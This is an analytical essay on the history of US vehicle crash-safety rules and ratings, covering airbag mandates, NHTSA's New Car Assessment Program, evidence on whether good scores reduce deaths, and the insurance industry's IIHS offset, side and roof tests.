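Since 1990, every new car had needed some form of automatic protection. A manufacturer that installed an airbag in 1992 was therefore choosing how to comply with one mandate, and it knew a stricter one was coming. Every new car did have two airbags a year before the law required them, but this is weaker support for the popular story than it appears.

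### Why manufacturers fitted airbags early

In the 1970s, manufacturers introduced airbags when a mandate looked close and withdrew them when it looked less likely. The first went into 831 Mercurys from the 1972 model year and 1,000 Chevrolets from 1973, all for company staff and corporate fleets. General Motors then offered airbags as an option on large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles. It sold 10,281 in two years, about a tenth of what it had planned to build in the first year, and then stopped offering them. The low sales suggest that few buyers wanted to pay extra for an airbag at the time, though they don't show how hard dealers tried to sell the option.

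Mercedes is a better example of a carmaker that installed airbags voluntarily. It was offering driver airbags by around the time of the 1984 rule and made them standard on all its 1986 cars. The federal government again helped as a customer by buying 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags for the 1985 model year.

Regulation seems to explain much of the timing after that. To encourage airbags, NHTSA let cars with a driver airbag keep a manual belt on the passenger side until the end of August 1993. Manufacturers made full use of this exemption, and cars with only a driver airbag peaked at 49% of sales in 1992–93. When the exemption ended, the share with airbags for both the driver and front passenger jumped from 14% to 58% in one model year.

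The mandate does not explain why manufacturers chose airbags over automatic belts, which cost less. Kahane says the public soon expressed a preference for airbags. In mid-1988 Chrysler, whose name is on the 1972 case, committed to switching from automatic belts to airbags within a few years, and by 1990–91 every domestic manufacturer had made driver airbags standard on some popular models. Unlike General Motors' customers in 1974, these buyers were choosing between airbags and automatic belts, because the 1984 rule had taken cars with only manual belts off the market.

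Light trucks give stronger evidence of demand. The automatic-protection requirement began to apply to them in September 1994, and by then most new ones already had at least a driver airbag. Chrysler had put driver airbags in some of its 1991 minivans and all of its 1992 ones. Most SUVs and vans had two airbags by 1996 or 1997, two to three years ahead of the deadline. Manufacturers knew from 1991 that the airbag requirement was coming, so adding airbags early was not purely voluntary either, but they moved much faster than they had to, whereas some had waited for the deadline with steering columns.

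Insurers supported airbags for a long time, mainly through purchases and lawsuits. In the early 1970s, Allstate bought 200 Fords with airbags for a joint trial with the company. State Farm's lawsuit preserved the mandate after 1981, and without that case there might have been no 1984 rule.

Fear of being sued over missing airbags was probably a weaker influence. Alexis Geier, who was badly hurt when her 1987 Honda hit a tree, argued that the car was defective because it had no driver airbag. The Department of Justice backed Honda, arguing that a verdict for Geier would conflict with the 1984 rule, which deliberately let manufacturers use other devices. Some federal appeals courts had already rejected similar claims, one of them in 1988, and the Supreme Court ruled for Honda in 2000. Until the courts settled the question, though, a cautious manufacturer may have seen the risk of a lawsuit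 as a reason to install airbags.

Crash ratings could not have started this process, because the government proposed automatic protection in 1969, ten years before its first rating test. Hollowell and Hackney report that the rating test was based on methods developed for FMVSS 208. Published scores may have increased buyers' interest in airbags around 1990, but the government's star ratings and the IIHS crash ratings came only after manufacturers had begun switching to airbags.

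### What the crash test did not measure

In 1972 the manufacturers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted what would happen to a human being. The Sixth Circuit did not rule on this, because the lack of repeatability was enough to decide the case. A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, and this mattered in two ways in the later history of airbags.

The first was an inflated estimate of the benefits. In 1977 NHTSA predicted that airbags would cut the risk of death by 40% for people not wearing belts and save 9,000 lives a year. It had assumed that because airbags protected dummies in barrier crashes at 35 mph, they would prevent practically all deaths in frontal crashes up to that severity. Before the 1984 rule, two of its analysts separately reviewed about 800 deaths of unbelted front-seat occupants. They concluded that airbags would probably not have helped in 72 to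 77% of cases, because the victims had hit the side of the car, been thrown out, or died in crashes that crushed the cabin or caused a fire. NHTSA roughly halved its prediction.

Airbags reduced car driver deaths by a measured 12%, the average of two comparisons. The first used cars with an airbag only for the driver. In these cars, 0.827 drivers died for each passenger killed, compared with 0.932 in cars with no airbags, a reduction of 11%. The second compared frontal deaths with deaths in other kinds of crash, before and after a model gained airbags. Frontal deaths made up about 65% of the total and fell by 20%, which reduced deaths overall by 13%.

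Seat belts, by comparison, cut the risk of death in cars by about 45% for people who wear them. The manufacturers had argued in 1972 that the government should get more people to wear belts, but projections at the time suggested that use would not exceed 60% even with devices or laws to increase it. State laws later raised drivers' belt use from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, and by 2012 use among front-seat occupants had reached 86%. Kahane estimates that belts saved 15,485 lives that year and frontal airbags 2,930. Airbags also help belted people, but the manufacturers' argument looks stronger now than it did to the court.

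The second problem was the danger to children. By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed that airbags had killed 29 infants in rear-facing seats and 162 other children in relatively low-speed crashes. The risk was known by 1972, when one airbag supplier told the government that it expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard. But the barrier test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and stopping it at 30 mph required a forceful airbag.

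In March 1997 NHTSA allowed manufacturers to use a gentler test, with the dummy on a sled, so that they could fit less forceful airbags. In 1998 Congress ordered the agency to improve protection for people of different sizes and to reduce the danger to children. In response, NHTSA restored a barrier test for unbelted occupants and added tests with dummies of several sizes. Between September 2003 and September 2006, manufacturers phased in airbags that inflate gently or not at all when a child is in the seat.

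## The government's crash ratings from 1979

NHTSA's crash ratings use the same barrier and dummies as the airbag rule but have a separate legal basis. In October 1972 Congress passed the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act. Title II required the Secretary of Transportation to find ways to give buyers comparable information about cars, including how well they protect people in a crash, how easily they are damaged and how hard they are to repair. Title I required binding standards for bumpers. Congress therefore asked for a rating and a mandate in one law, six years after giving the government general power to set standards.

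NHTSA did not crash a car for a rating until nearly seven years after the act passed. Problems with its test dummy may explain the first part of the delay. Weeks after the act passed, the Sixth Circuit rejected the dummy because its readings were inconsistent, which also made it unsuitable for comparing cars. But the agency had a better specification within about a year, so the rest of the delay looks more like a matter of priorities. NHTSA set up the programme in 1978, after President Carter put Joan Claybrook, a former colleague of Ralph Nader, in charge of the agency. It ran the first rating test on 21 May 1979 and published the first results that October.

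Ward, in *#NCAP40*, credits Claybrook's NHTSA with being the first to combine binding standards and consumer information systematically. (David Ward launched Global NCAP, which promotes similar ratings around the world, so he is hardly a neutral judge.)

### Why 35 mph

For the ratings, NHTSA used the existing head-on barrier test from FMVSS 208, with the same limits on readings from the dummies' instruments, but raised the speed from 30 to 35 mph. This increased the crash energy by 36%, because energy rises with the square of speed ((35/30)² ≈ 1.36). The car also rebounds from the wall at about 4 mph, so its total change in speed is about 39 mph.

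The agency chose 35 mph after crashing three 1980 Chevrolet Citations, a model it considered one of the safest new cars on sale. The head reading in the table is the Head Injury Criterion, which combines how hard the head decelerates and for how long. FMVSS 208 allowed a maximum score of 1,000.

| Test speed | Crush at the front of the car | Driver's head reading |
|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 21.4 inches | 845 |
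| 40 mph | 29.0 inches | 1,039 |
| 48 mph | 40.3 inches | 4,167 |

At 40 mph the fuel system also failed, and at 48 mph the cabin was badly distorted. NHTSA had been advised not to choose a crash so severe that a whole class of cars would fail. A good car could pass at 35 mph, but of the 13 models that NHTSA crashed at that speed in 1979, only four kept both front-seat dummies within the limits.

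The ratings were therefore based on a federal standard, but they went beyond it by more than the extra 5 mph. In 1979, cars with ordinary seat belts could comply with FMVSS 208 without passing the dummy test. The injury limits applied only to the few cars with automatic protection. NHTSA had written the test for a mandate that was not yet fully in force, and the ratings were the first wide use of the test.

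A rating could also tolerate a less precise measurement than a safety standard could. In the early 1980s NHTSA repeated the test 14 times at three laboratories, using consecutively built 1982 Citations. By the formula now in use, the standard deviation of the driver's head reading was 26% of the average, and the chest reading's was 10%. The Sixth Circuit's demand for identical results applied to safety standards, not consumer information, so NHTSA could publish scores without meeting it. The drawback for buyers was that a modest difference between two cars' scores might be due to chance.

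In the 1979 tests, NHTSA also put a dummy the size of a six-year-old in the back seat, but it appears never to have published the results. The dummy wore a lap belt, the only belt that most rear seats had. Its head reading averaged 2,711, more than twice the driver's, because its upper body folded over the belt and its head struck the seat in front, the floor or its own legs. It was nearly 25 years before NHTSA put another dummy in the back seat for a frontal rating test.

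### From readings to stars

At first NHTSA published the raw crash-test readings, which meant little to anyone who did not know what a head reading of 900 implied. In 1980 it released *The Car Book*, a buyer's guide that covered the safety of small cars, and in the 1990s it converted the readings into star ratings.

Side-impact ratings followed in 1996, and NHTSA built them the same way. In the side-impact standard, FMVSS 214, a moving barrier strikes the car at 33.5 mph. The rating test used 38.5 mph, giving the barrier 32% more energy. Buyers had to look the ratings up until September 2007, when a law Congress passed in 2005 began requiring manufacturers to print the stars on new cars' window stickers.

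The last major overhaul of the crash tests is now 15 years old. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) scheduled it for the 2010 model year, but it took effect with 2011 models. NHTSA added a test in which the car slides sideways into a pole, and put a dummy the size of a small woman in the front passenger seat. It also began recommending technologies that help drivers avoid crashes, starting with electronic stability control, forward collision warning and lane departure warning.

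### Whether good scores meant fewer deaths

NHTSA had been publishing crash-test results for about 12 years when Congress, in the appropriations act for 1992, required it to show through a study that the results predicted deaths and injuries on the road. Kahane (1994) is the most detailed part of that study.

A model's death rate is a poor guide to how well it protects people, because the rate depends so much on who drives it. A sports car popular with young men will have a high death rate even if its structure is excellent. Kahane avoided this problem by studying only head-on collisions between two cars. Both cars are in the same crash, and once they hit, it hardly matters which driver was more careful. Who survives depends mainly on the cars' weights, the drivers' age and sex, and how well each car protects its driver.

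Kahane adjusted for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex, which can greatly affect the risk of death. In fatal collisions between 3,000-pound cars driven by 20-year-old men and 2,500-pound cars driven by 50-year-old women, Kahane's formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women as among the men. NHTSA's staff then searched the national database of fatal crashes for collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and both cars matched a model that the agency had tested. They found 396 such collisions, involving cars from model years 1979 to 1991.

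For example, in 125 of the collisions, one car had recorded a chest reading above 56 g (56 times the acceleration of gravity) in the rating test and the other had recorded 56 g or less. After the adjustments, the expected number of driver deaths was 68.2 in the cars with higher readings, where 80 drivers died, and 77.6 in the cars with lower readings, where 74 died. Kahane divided the ratio of actual deaths (74/80) by the ratio of expected deaths (77.6/68.2) and got 0.81, so the risk of death was 19% lower in the cars with better chest scores.

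Other ways of dividing the cars gave reductions of 14 to 26%, all statistically significant. Overall, Kahane concluded that the driver of a car with a good combined score had a 20 to 25% lower risk of death than the driver of an equally heavy car with a poor one. Leg readings predicted deaths about as well as chest readings did, although leg injuries are rarely fatal. Kahane could not fully explain this, but noted that well-designed cars tend to have low readings everywhere.

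That figure may be slightly too high. Kahane chose 56 g because it gave the largest difference that a sample of about 120 crashes could show. The weights in the best-performing combined score were also fitted to the same deaths it was meant to predict, and on a narrower set of 310 collisions they were no longer quite the best. Kahane discloses all this, and the link held in every variation the staff tried, which makes it unlikely to be an accident of the method.

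A more important limitation is that Kahane's comparisons generally set the worst fifth of cars against the rest. They are good evidence that a buyer in the 1980s should have avoided a car with a bad score, but much weaker evidence that a five-star car is safer than a four-star one. The cutoffs that best predicted deaths were also close to the injury limits already in FMVSS 208, so the most useful thing a buyer could learn about the risk of death was roughly whether a car would still meet those limits at 5 mph above the legal test speed.

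Other researchers have reached less favourable conclusions. In 1983 a comparison of the first three years of scores with death records found almost no relationship between them. Each year, 207 drivers died per million registered cars in models that had met the head limit, and 217 in models that had failed it. These rates mix the car's effect with the driver's, a problem Kahane's method avoids. A 2004 analysis is stronger evidence because it controlled for other factors. It matched scores to injuries in crashes from 1994 to 1998 and found that head and chest readings were poor predictors of brain and chest injuries.

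### What made cars better

Cars improved quickly in the rating test, and their drivers became less likely to die in head-on collisions. These are Kahane's figures:

| | 1979–82 models | 1983–86 models | 1987–91 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death in head-on collisions (average = 100) | 119 | 95 | 91 |
| Cars with a poor combined score | 49% | 14% | 9% |
| Average head reading | 1,052 | 915 | 827 |
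| Average chest reading | 54.9 g | 46.8 g | 46.5 g |

Almost all the reduction in risk came between the first two groups. The further 4% fall after 1986 was not statistically significant. Kahane says the study cannot determine how much of the improvement the ratings caused.

The dates rule out some other explanations. Hardly any cars had airbags before the 1987 model year, when the automatic-protection rule also took effect. State seat belt laws cannot be responsible either, because every driver in the sample was wearing a belt.

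A mandate that never took effect is harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement. The 1977 rule on automatic protection would have made manufacturers meet the injury limits of FMVSS 208, starting with large cars. In April 1981 the government put off the first deadline by a year, to the 1983 model year, and that October it repealed the rule. Manufacturers must have done some of the design work for their 1983 models before the repeal. A car designed for a 30 mph test would probably also have done better at 35 mph, so part of the improvement that looks like a response to the ratings may have been preparation for the rule.

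Still, the ratings probably had a considerable effect of their own. Scores kept improving after the repeal, and by the early 1990s most cars met the limits at 35 mph, though the law required this only at 30 mph. A manufacturer concerned only with compliance would have had little reason to go that far. Some makers also improved particular models soon after a bad result. For instance, the 1981 Honda Civic did better than the 1979 model, which had done poorly.

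NHTSA later raised the speed of the belted test in FMVSS 208 to 35 mph, the speed it already used for its crash ratings. This is the part of the ratings' history that comes closest to the popular story. The agency published scores at 35 mph, most manufacturers learned to meet the limits at that speed, and the agency then made it compulsory. NHTSA had the authority to raise the speed all along, but by then it also had years of results from ordinary production cars showing that the change was practicable.

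### One occupant in three hundred

A 35 mph crash into a solid wall is unusual. Between 1994 and 2015, only 0.33% of belted occupants in frontal crashes serious enough to need a tow truck had a change in speed of 35 to 40 mph, the range that includes the rating test. Critics argue that the test has little to do with the crashes most people have, and that for the past 20 years manufacturers have only tuned their belts and airbags to earn stars.

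The 0.33% figure understates the test's importance. Those crashes accounted for 8.6% of severe injuries, about 26 times their share of the people involved, and it makes sense to test a crash in which people get hurt. But the critics are right that one test at one speed leaves out a great deal. About half of all severe injuries to belted occupants happened in frontal crashes below 26 mph.

They also worry that designing for the test could do harm. A stiffer front end keeps the engine and steering column out of the cabin in a fast crash, but in a slower one it stops the car more abruptly and passes more force to the people inside. Crash records partly fit this account. In crashes with a change in speed of 35 to 40 mph, the risk of severe injury was 14.1% in 1988–91 and 7.3% in 1994–2015. For changes of 20 to 30 mph, the risk was higher in the later period. The comparison is rough because the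 earlier figures cover only drivers and the later ones include passengers.

The claim that nothing has improved for decades rests on weaker evidence. Among belted drivers in frontal crashes, 1.66% suffered serious or fatal injuries in 1961–89 models and 1.39% in 2010–21 models. The standard errors are 0.37 and 0.33 points, so the difference of 0.27 points has a standard error of about 0.5 points. These figures are compatible with either a substantial rise in risk or a fall of about three-quarters. They also don't contradict Kahane's finding, which covered deaths in head-on collisions in models up to 1991.

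Repeated crash tests support the idea that the largest gains came early, at least for the chest. In small and mid-size cars from five manufacturers, the driver's chest reading fell by 18% between about 1980 and 1990, and by 2020 it was only 22% below its 1980 level. The head reading fell by 40% in the first decade and was 76% below its 1980 level by 2020. The changes after 1990 were not statistically significant, but a sample of five or six cars per decade could easily miss a real improvement.

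### When nearly every car gets four or five stars

Star ratings help buyers choose only if different cars get different ratings. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* says that nearly all manufacturers now earn four or five stars, and calls the rating "a mere participation trophy". This is partly because NHTSA awards five stars to any car below a fixed level of risk, so more cars qualified as they became safer. Kahane's comparison of the worst fifth of cars with the rest was useful when half of new models did badly, but buyers now have few low-scoring cars to avoid.

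As a rule of thumb, Ward suggests making the test harder when most models get five stars. The European programme, Euro NCAP, revises its tests every five years.

Carmakers earned the checkmarks for driver assistance even faster than they earned high star ratings. When NHTSA began recommending forward collision warning in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that met its criteria, and by 2023, 92% did. For automatic braking before an imminent collision, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models. NHTSA cites these figures as evidence that a simple checkmark encourages manufacturers to improve. But the figures have no comparison group, and over much of the same period carmakers were also working towards their public pledge to make automatic emergency braking standard.

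### Eleven years of updates

NHTSA tried to modernise the ratings well before cars were earning so many stars. NHTSA (2015) set out plans that December to use more lifelike dummies and to assess pedestrian protection, headlight performance and blind spot detection. The same month, Congress passed a law requiring the agency to put crash-avoidance information on window stickers beside the crash ratings.

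The agency took nearly nine years to close that proceeding. Vice's *Unsafe at Many Speeds* blames much of the delay on the procedure, in which NHTSA asks for comments, drafts a plan and then asks for comments again. This sequence is unlikely to fit into one presidential term, so a new administration can abandon what the last one started. The 2015 proposal came out 13 months before President Obama left office.

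In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to finish updating the ratings. It also required a ten-year plan for the ratings, revised at least every four years. NHTSA published a new proposal in March 2022 and final decisions in November and December 2024. The first decision created the pedestrian crash tests. The second, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), added blind spot warning, blind spot intervention, lane keeping assistance and automatic braking for pedestrians.

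It also made the existing braking test much harder. In the new version, a car approaches a dummy vehicle that is stationary, moving slowly or braking. In one set of tests, the driver does nothing and speeds range from 25 to 50 mph. In a second set, a robot presses the brake pedal about a second after the warning, and speeds reach 62 mph. The car gets one attempt at each combination and fails the whole assessment if it touches the target once. Engineers also check that the system does not brake hard when there is nothing to hit.

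The mandate came first in this case too. NHTSA issued a binding standard on automatic braking in May 2024, seven months before it finalized the new rating tests, and made the two sets of tests compatible so that a manufacturer could satisfy both with one system. The standard does not apply to most manufacturers until September 2029, but NHTSA planned to start awarding the new checkmarks with 2026 models. The agency was therefore using the rating to get the technology into cars sooner than its mandate would.

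NHTSA did not keep to that schedule. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents nearly all major carmakers (Insurance Journal, 2025), asked for a delay of at least a year. Its best argument was that NHTSA had not yet published the procedures for the pedestrian crash tests, so nobody could be sure what a car had to do to pass. It also wanted time to redesign vehicles and buy equipment, and objected that a checkmark would not let buyers distinguish an excellent system from an adequate one. NHTSA granted the delay that September.

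NHTSA accepted only part of the argument. It saw no need to wait until most cars could pass, since the ratings are supposed to reward performance above the legal minimum. It still gave 2026 models credit if their makers attested that they passed the new driver-assistance tests. But it agreed that manufacturers could hardly prepare for pedestrian tests it had not published, and it followed the delay by issuing the procedures.

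The episode fits Ward's complaint that carmakers' trade associations move only as fast as their least competitive member, though here the agency had given the associations a good reason to ask.

The new programme finally began with 2027 models. NHTSA published pedestrian results in September 2026 from tests that fire dummy heads at the bonnet and windscreen, an upper leg at the bonnet's front edge and a whole lower limb at the bumper. A box on each model's ratings page shows whether it passed, failed, is awaiting a result or has no submission from its maker, so buyers can at least see which companies have not taken part.

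In May, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2026) proposed adding rear automatic braking, which stops a reversing car before it hits a pedestrian. The agency extended the comment period by 30 days, to 26 August, again at the Alliance's request.

That August NHTSA also proposed dropping two older tests. One uses a sharp steering manoeuvre to show whether a vehicle tips up. The agency would replace this test, which was written for a rating, with a manoeuvre from the ESC standard, which was written for a mandate. The other checks whether side airbags could hurt someone sitting too close to them. According to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, the agency believes both tests have achieved their original safety goals. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) gives a different reason for ending the airbag tests: their results are hard to reproduce and have not been shown to match injuries in real crashes.

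The same proposal would delay the ten-year plan. An earlier version, NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations*, covered 2024 to 2028 and included an angled frontal crash, a small female dummy in the driver's seat, and automatic braking for cyclists and motorcyclists. Some of these would address the complaint that the ratings depend too heavily on one kind of crash and one size of driver. The new plan runs from 2026 to 2035. PolicyRisk reports that it would delay star-style ratings for crash avoidance by one year and the updated crash ratings by two. The redesigned window sticker, meant to show the crash-avoidance information that Congress asked for in 2015, would also be delayed by two years.

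## The insurance industry's crash ratings

IIHS can change a test without a rulemaking, a comment period or a vote in Congress. Since 1995 it has repeatedly toughened or replaced its ratings once most cars did well in them. It can pressure carmakers only through publicity, so its ratings are better evidence than the government's of what published scores can do without legal force.

### Who pays for the tests

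Insurers fund the whole cost of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS's *Member groups* lists the companies and associations that support the institute and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims. According to IIHS's *Membership*, the more than 100 member insurers write 94% of the country's liability premiums for private cars. Each contributes in proportion to its premiums. The institute spent about $34 million in 2024.

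A liability insurer pays when its customer injures someone or damages their property, so milder injuries mean smaller claims. No single insurer would gain much by funding crash tests alone, though, because a safer Ford also saves money for every other company that insures Fords. Insurers get around this by sharing the cost. They care about repair bills as well as injuries, and from 1992 to 2010 IIHS also ran low-speed crash tests to measure the damage.

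The institute has never treated ratings as a substitute for mandates. In its history, IIHS counts itself among the advocates who "lobbied for decades" for an airbag requirement, although it tells prospective members that it does not lobby. In 2004 it urged NHTSA to require a version of the institute's main frontal test.

These are its main crash tests:

| First used | Test | What happens | Speed | Federal counterpart |
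|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Moderate overlap | 40% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a crushable barrier | 40 mph | None at this speed |
| 2003 | Side | A 3,300-pound barrier as tall as an SUV's front hits the driver's side | 31 mph | FMVSS 214, upgraded in 2007 |
| 2009 | Roof strength | A metal plate presses on one side of the roof | About 1/8 inch per second | FMVSS 216, upgraded in 2009 |
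| 2012 | Small overlap | 25% of the front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier | 40 mph | None |
| 2017 | Small overlap, passenger side | The same crash on the right | 40 mph | None |
| 2021 | Updated side | A 4,200-pound barrier hits the driver's side | 37 mph | FMVSS 214 |
| 2022 | Updated moderate overlap | The 1995 crash, with a second dummy behind the driver | 40 mph | None at this speed |

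### The offset standard that NHTSA dropped

NHTSA's frontal rating test spreads the crash across the full width of the car. The car stops abruptly and crushes relatively little, so the test mainly strains the belts and airbags. When only 40% of the front hits the barrier, a smaller part of the structure has to absorb the energy, and the cabin is more likely to buckle. IIHS engineers measure how far the wreckage pushed into the cabin, read the dummy's instruments and study how the dummy moved, then grade the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

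The best-known private crash rating in America, from IIHS, grew out of preparations for a European mandate. European researchers had developed the crash test for use in regulation, and NHTSA explained in the Federal Register (2004) that IIHS essentially adopted their procedure and raised the speed from 35 to 40 mph, which adds about 31% to the energy. The European Union made the 35 mph version compulsory for new models in October 1998 and for all new cars five years later.

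The United States came close to adopting a mandate too. In 1996 Congress told NHTSA to work toward an offset standard, and the agency ran more than 25 offset crashes between 1998 and 2002. In December 2001 the White House office that reviews regulations asked NHTSA to consider giving the standard higher priority. NHTSA estimated that an offset requirement would prevent 1,300 to 8,000 leg injuries a year. These injuries are rarely fatal but are among the most costly in the long term.

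The agency worried, however, that a vehicle redesigned to survive an offset crash might do more harm to whatever it hit. It took six models whose IIHS ratings had improved after a redesign and crashed the old and new versions of each into a 1997 Honda Accord. The crashes simulated two vehicles meeting at a 30-degree angle, each travelling at 35 mph. In five of the six pairs, the redesigned vehicle produced a higher head reading in the Accord's driver dummy than the old version did, and in four it produced a higher chest reading. The effect was smaller when a car struck the Accord than when an SUV did.

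In August 2005 NHTSA withdrew the proposal. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2005) gives the danger to other vehicles as a central reason, along with several gaps in the evidence. The benefit estimate relied on a few crashes, none of them involving the newest airbags, and the instrumented dummy legs were not ready for use in a standard.

NHTSA also had no objective way to convert damage to the cabin into a number of injuries. IIHS had argued that measuring cabin damage was essential, because good readings from one dummy in one position are weak evidence of how people of other sizes would fare. A federal standard has to use objective terms, but IIHS, as a private rater, can mark a car down because the airbag did not stay between the driver and the hard parts of the interior, a criterion that NHTSA called subjective.

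IIHS thought NHTSA should ignore the Accord crashes because some of the redesigned vehicles were heavier or rode higher than the old ones, so the tests could not isolate the effect of a stiffer front end. NHTSA replied that the new vehicles were more dangerous to the Accord whatever the cause. This reply was weak, because if an SUV gained weight for reasons unrelated to offset crashes, an offset requirement would not have caused the extra harm. But General Motors told NHTSA that its vehicles had become stiffer in order to do well in offset tests, so the agency's worry had some basis.

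Another of the carmakers' arguments for delay was that they had publicly committed to redesign their light trucks by September 2009 so that the energy-absorbing parts of the front would line up with the bumpers of cars, either directly or through an added structure. General Motors and the manufacturers' trade association asked NHTSA to wait for this voluntary work to mature before proposing any requirement. The agency did not accept that a standard had to wait, and pointed out that the later stages of the commitment were only promises to do research. Still, the carmakers had used a voluntary programme as a reason to put off a mandate, which is the reverse of the sequence in the popular story.

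NHTSA said it would do more testing and then return with a standard for lighter vehicles, at 35 to 37 mph. It never issued one. FMVSS 208 does contain an offset test, but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

Carmakers redesigned their vehicles anyway, which is the clearest case in the American record of a rating having the effect of a mandate. Fewer than a quarter of the 1995–98 cars and passenger vans that IIHS tested earned a good rating, compared with about half of the 1999–2001 models. Nearly every vehicle has earned one since the 2013 model year. For part of this period, manufacturers had reason to expect a federal standard, and those that sold the same models in Europe had to pass the 35 mph test there. But neither factor explains why cars kept improving after 2005, or why they met a 40 mph test that no government required.

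### Did good offset ratings save lives?

Most of the evidence comes from IIHS, which is evaluating its own tests. Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) compared drivers in head-on collisions between rated vehicles. The odds of dying were about 74% lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor, with confidence limits of 28% and 91%. In a broader set of two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles, the reduction was 34% and not statistically significant.

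NHTSA reviewed this research before it dropped the offset proposal and found it unconvincing. It objected that vehicles with poor ratings might simply be older or lighter, and that Farmer had not examined how the ratings were related to these factors or to drivers' age and sex. It also noted that cars rated good had a higher death rate in frontal crashes than those rated acceptable or marginal.

A later IIHS analysis of 14 years of crash data gave a smaller figure. It found that a driver in a model rated good was 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than a driver in one rated poor. In 2007, university researchers checked both the government's and IIHS's frontal ratings and found that the ratings generally matched death rates for cars but failed to predict them for trucks. Together, the studies support avoiding a car with a poor rating, but they are much less informative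 about the grades between poor and good.

### Side crashes: a rating, a pledge and a standard

The government was already rating cars for side crashes when IIHS began its own side test in 2003. The federal test used a barrier from the early 1980s, when most vehicles were cars. The barrier's front end was lower than the dummies' heads and pushed against the strong lower part of the door frame, which a tall vehicle often misses. IIHS built a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup. The IIHS test was slower than the government's but harder on the car, and it put dummies the size of small women in the driver's seat and the seat behind it.

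The institute scores this test with demerit points. A weak structure can add 10 points, and a poor head or neck reading adds 20 for each dummy. A car with a total of 6 or less gets a good rating, and one with 34 or more gets a poor rating.

In 2003 carmakers also publicly committed to fit side airbags that protect the head, because SUVs were so dangerous to people in cars they struck from the side. They faced no legal penalty for breaking the commitment. (IIHS and NHTSA later used the same kind of pledge for automatic braking.) NHTSA acted last, in 2007, when it upgraded the federal standard, FMVSS 214, by adding a sideways crash into a pole, which tests head protection. The new requirements started to take effect in 2010.

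Much of the change in cars came before that date. Teoh and Lund report in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* that 17% of the vehicles tested in 2003 earned a good rating. That share was more than half by 2007 and 100% in 2010. By then, 77% of new models came standard with side airbags for the head and torso.

The pledge and the rating began in the same year, so these figures cannot show how much each contributed. From 2007, manufacturers also knew what the federal standard would require. But a good rating required more than the pledge did. No vehicle earned one without head-protecting airbags, and some vehicles that had them were still rated poor because the rest of the car did not protect people well enough.

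Teoh and Lund tested whether this extra demand mattered. They studied only vehicles with head and torso airbags as standard, and calculated the share of drivers who died in police-reported crashes on the left side of the vehicle. Between 2000 and 2009, 64 of about 18,400 drivers died in vehicles rated poor, or 347 per 100,000. In vehicles rated good, 150 of about 163,700 died, or 92 per 100,000. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, they found that the risk of death was 70% lower in vehicles rated good than in those rated poor, 64% lower in those rated acceptable and 49% lower in those rated marginal.

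The strength of the car's side was the best predictor of survival, and the only part of the score with a statistically significant link to deaths when all parts were analyzed together. This suggests the rating achieved something that a promise to fit airbags would not have.

The 70% figure may be too high, because better-rated vehicles may also have had more careful drivers or other safety equipment. Per registered vehicle, the death rate for people in vehicles with good ratings was also 57% lower in frontal crashes and 65% lower in rear crashes, almost as large as the 68% difference for people on the struck side. Teoh and Lund argue that a stronger cabin helps in every kind of crash, which is plausible. Both worked for IIHS, and Lund was its president.

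Few outside studies have checked the institute's ratings. Kahane listed its side tests among the programmes that NHTSA had not evaluated by 2015. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between side ratings and deaths among adults in the back. Among passengers hit on their own side of the vehicle, 58% of those in vehicles with good ratings died, compared with 55% of those in vehicles with poor ratings. However, only 172 of these passengers were in rated vehicles. The data also covered only crashes in which somebody died, so a crash in which a stronger car saved everyone on board would usually be missing.

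### Roofs: three times the car's weight or four

A federal standard for roof strength, FMVSS 216, took effect in September 1973, 36 years before the insurance industry began rating roofs. It required a car's roof to withstand 1.5 times the car's weight. In the test, a machine presses an angled metal plate against the edge of the roof and records the greatest force the roof resists before crushing by 5 inches. The strength-to-weight ratio is that force divided by the car's weight.

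Researchers disagreed about whether a higher ratio of roof strength to vehicle weight saved lives. In 2008 IIHS measured the roof strength of 11 midsize SUVs and compared the results with injuries in rollovers. Automotive Fleet (2008) reported that the risk of death or incapacitating injury was 39 to 57% lower in the models with the strongest roofs than in those with the weakest, which contradicted two earlier studies. NHTSA was then proposing to raise the minimum ratio to 2.5. IIHS asked for at least 3.0 in evidence published by the Senate commerce committee.

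NHTSA's final rule, issued on 30 April 2009, set the minimum at 3.0. It also extended the test to both sides of the roof, required some headroom to remain, and set a minimum of 1.5 for vehicles weighing between 6,000 and 10,000 pounds fully loaded, which had been exempt (Kweon, 2020, *Evaluation of FMVSS No. 216a, Roof Crush Resistance, Upgraded Standard*). Manufacturers had to phase in the new roofs from 2012.

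IIHS launched its roof ratings in the same year as the rule. To be rated good, a roof had to withstand 4 times the car's weight. An acceptable rating required 3.25 times and a marginal one 2.5, so a car that just met the new federal minimum of 3 would have been rated marginal. The 2010 Buick LaCrosse's roof withstood 19,571 pounds, or 4.9 times the car's weight. It needed to withstand about 12,000 pounds to satisfy the law and 16,000 for a good rating. The comparison is not exact, because IIHS pressed on only one side of the roof and set no headroom requirement.

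If the institute influenced the law here, it did so through its research rather than its scores, because it published its evidence and asked for 3.0 before it had rated any roofs. The final rule used the same number, but that alone does not prove NHTSA followed the institute's advice.

In 2022 IIHS stopped rating roof strength. By then virtually every vehicle had a good rating, and the institute considered the new federal standard similar to its own requirement.

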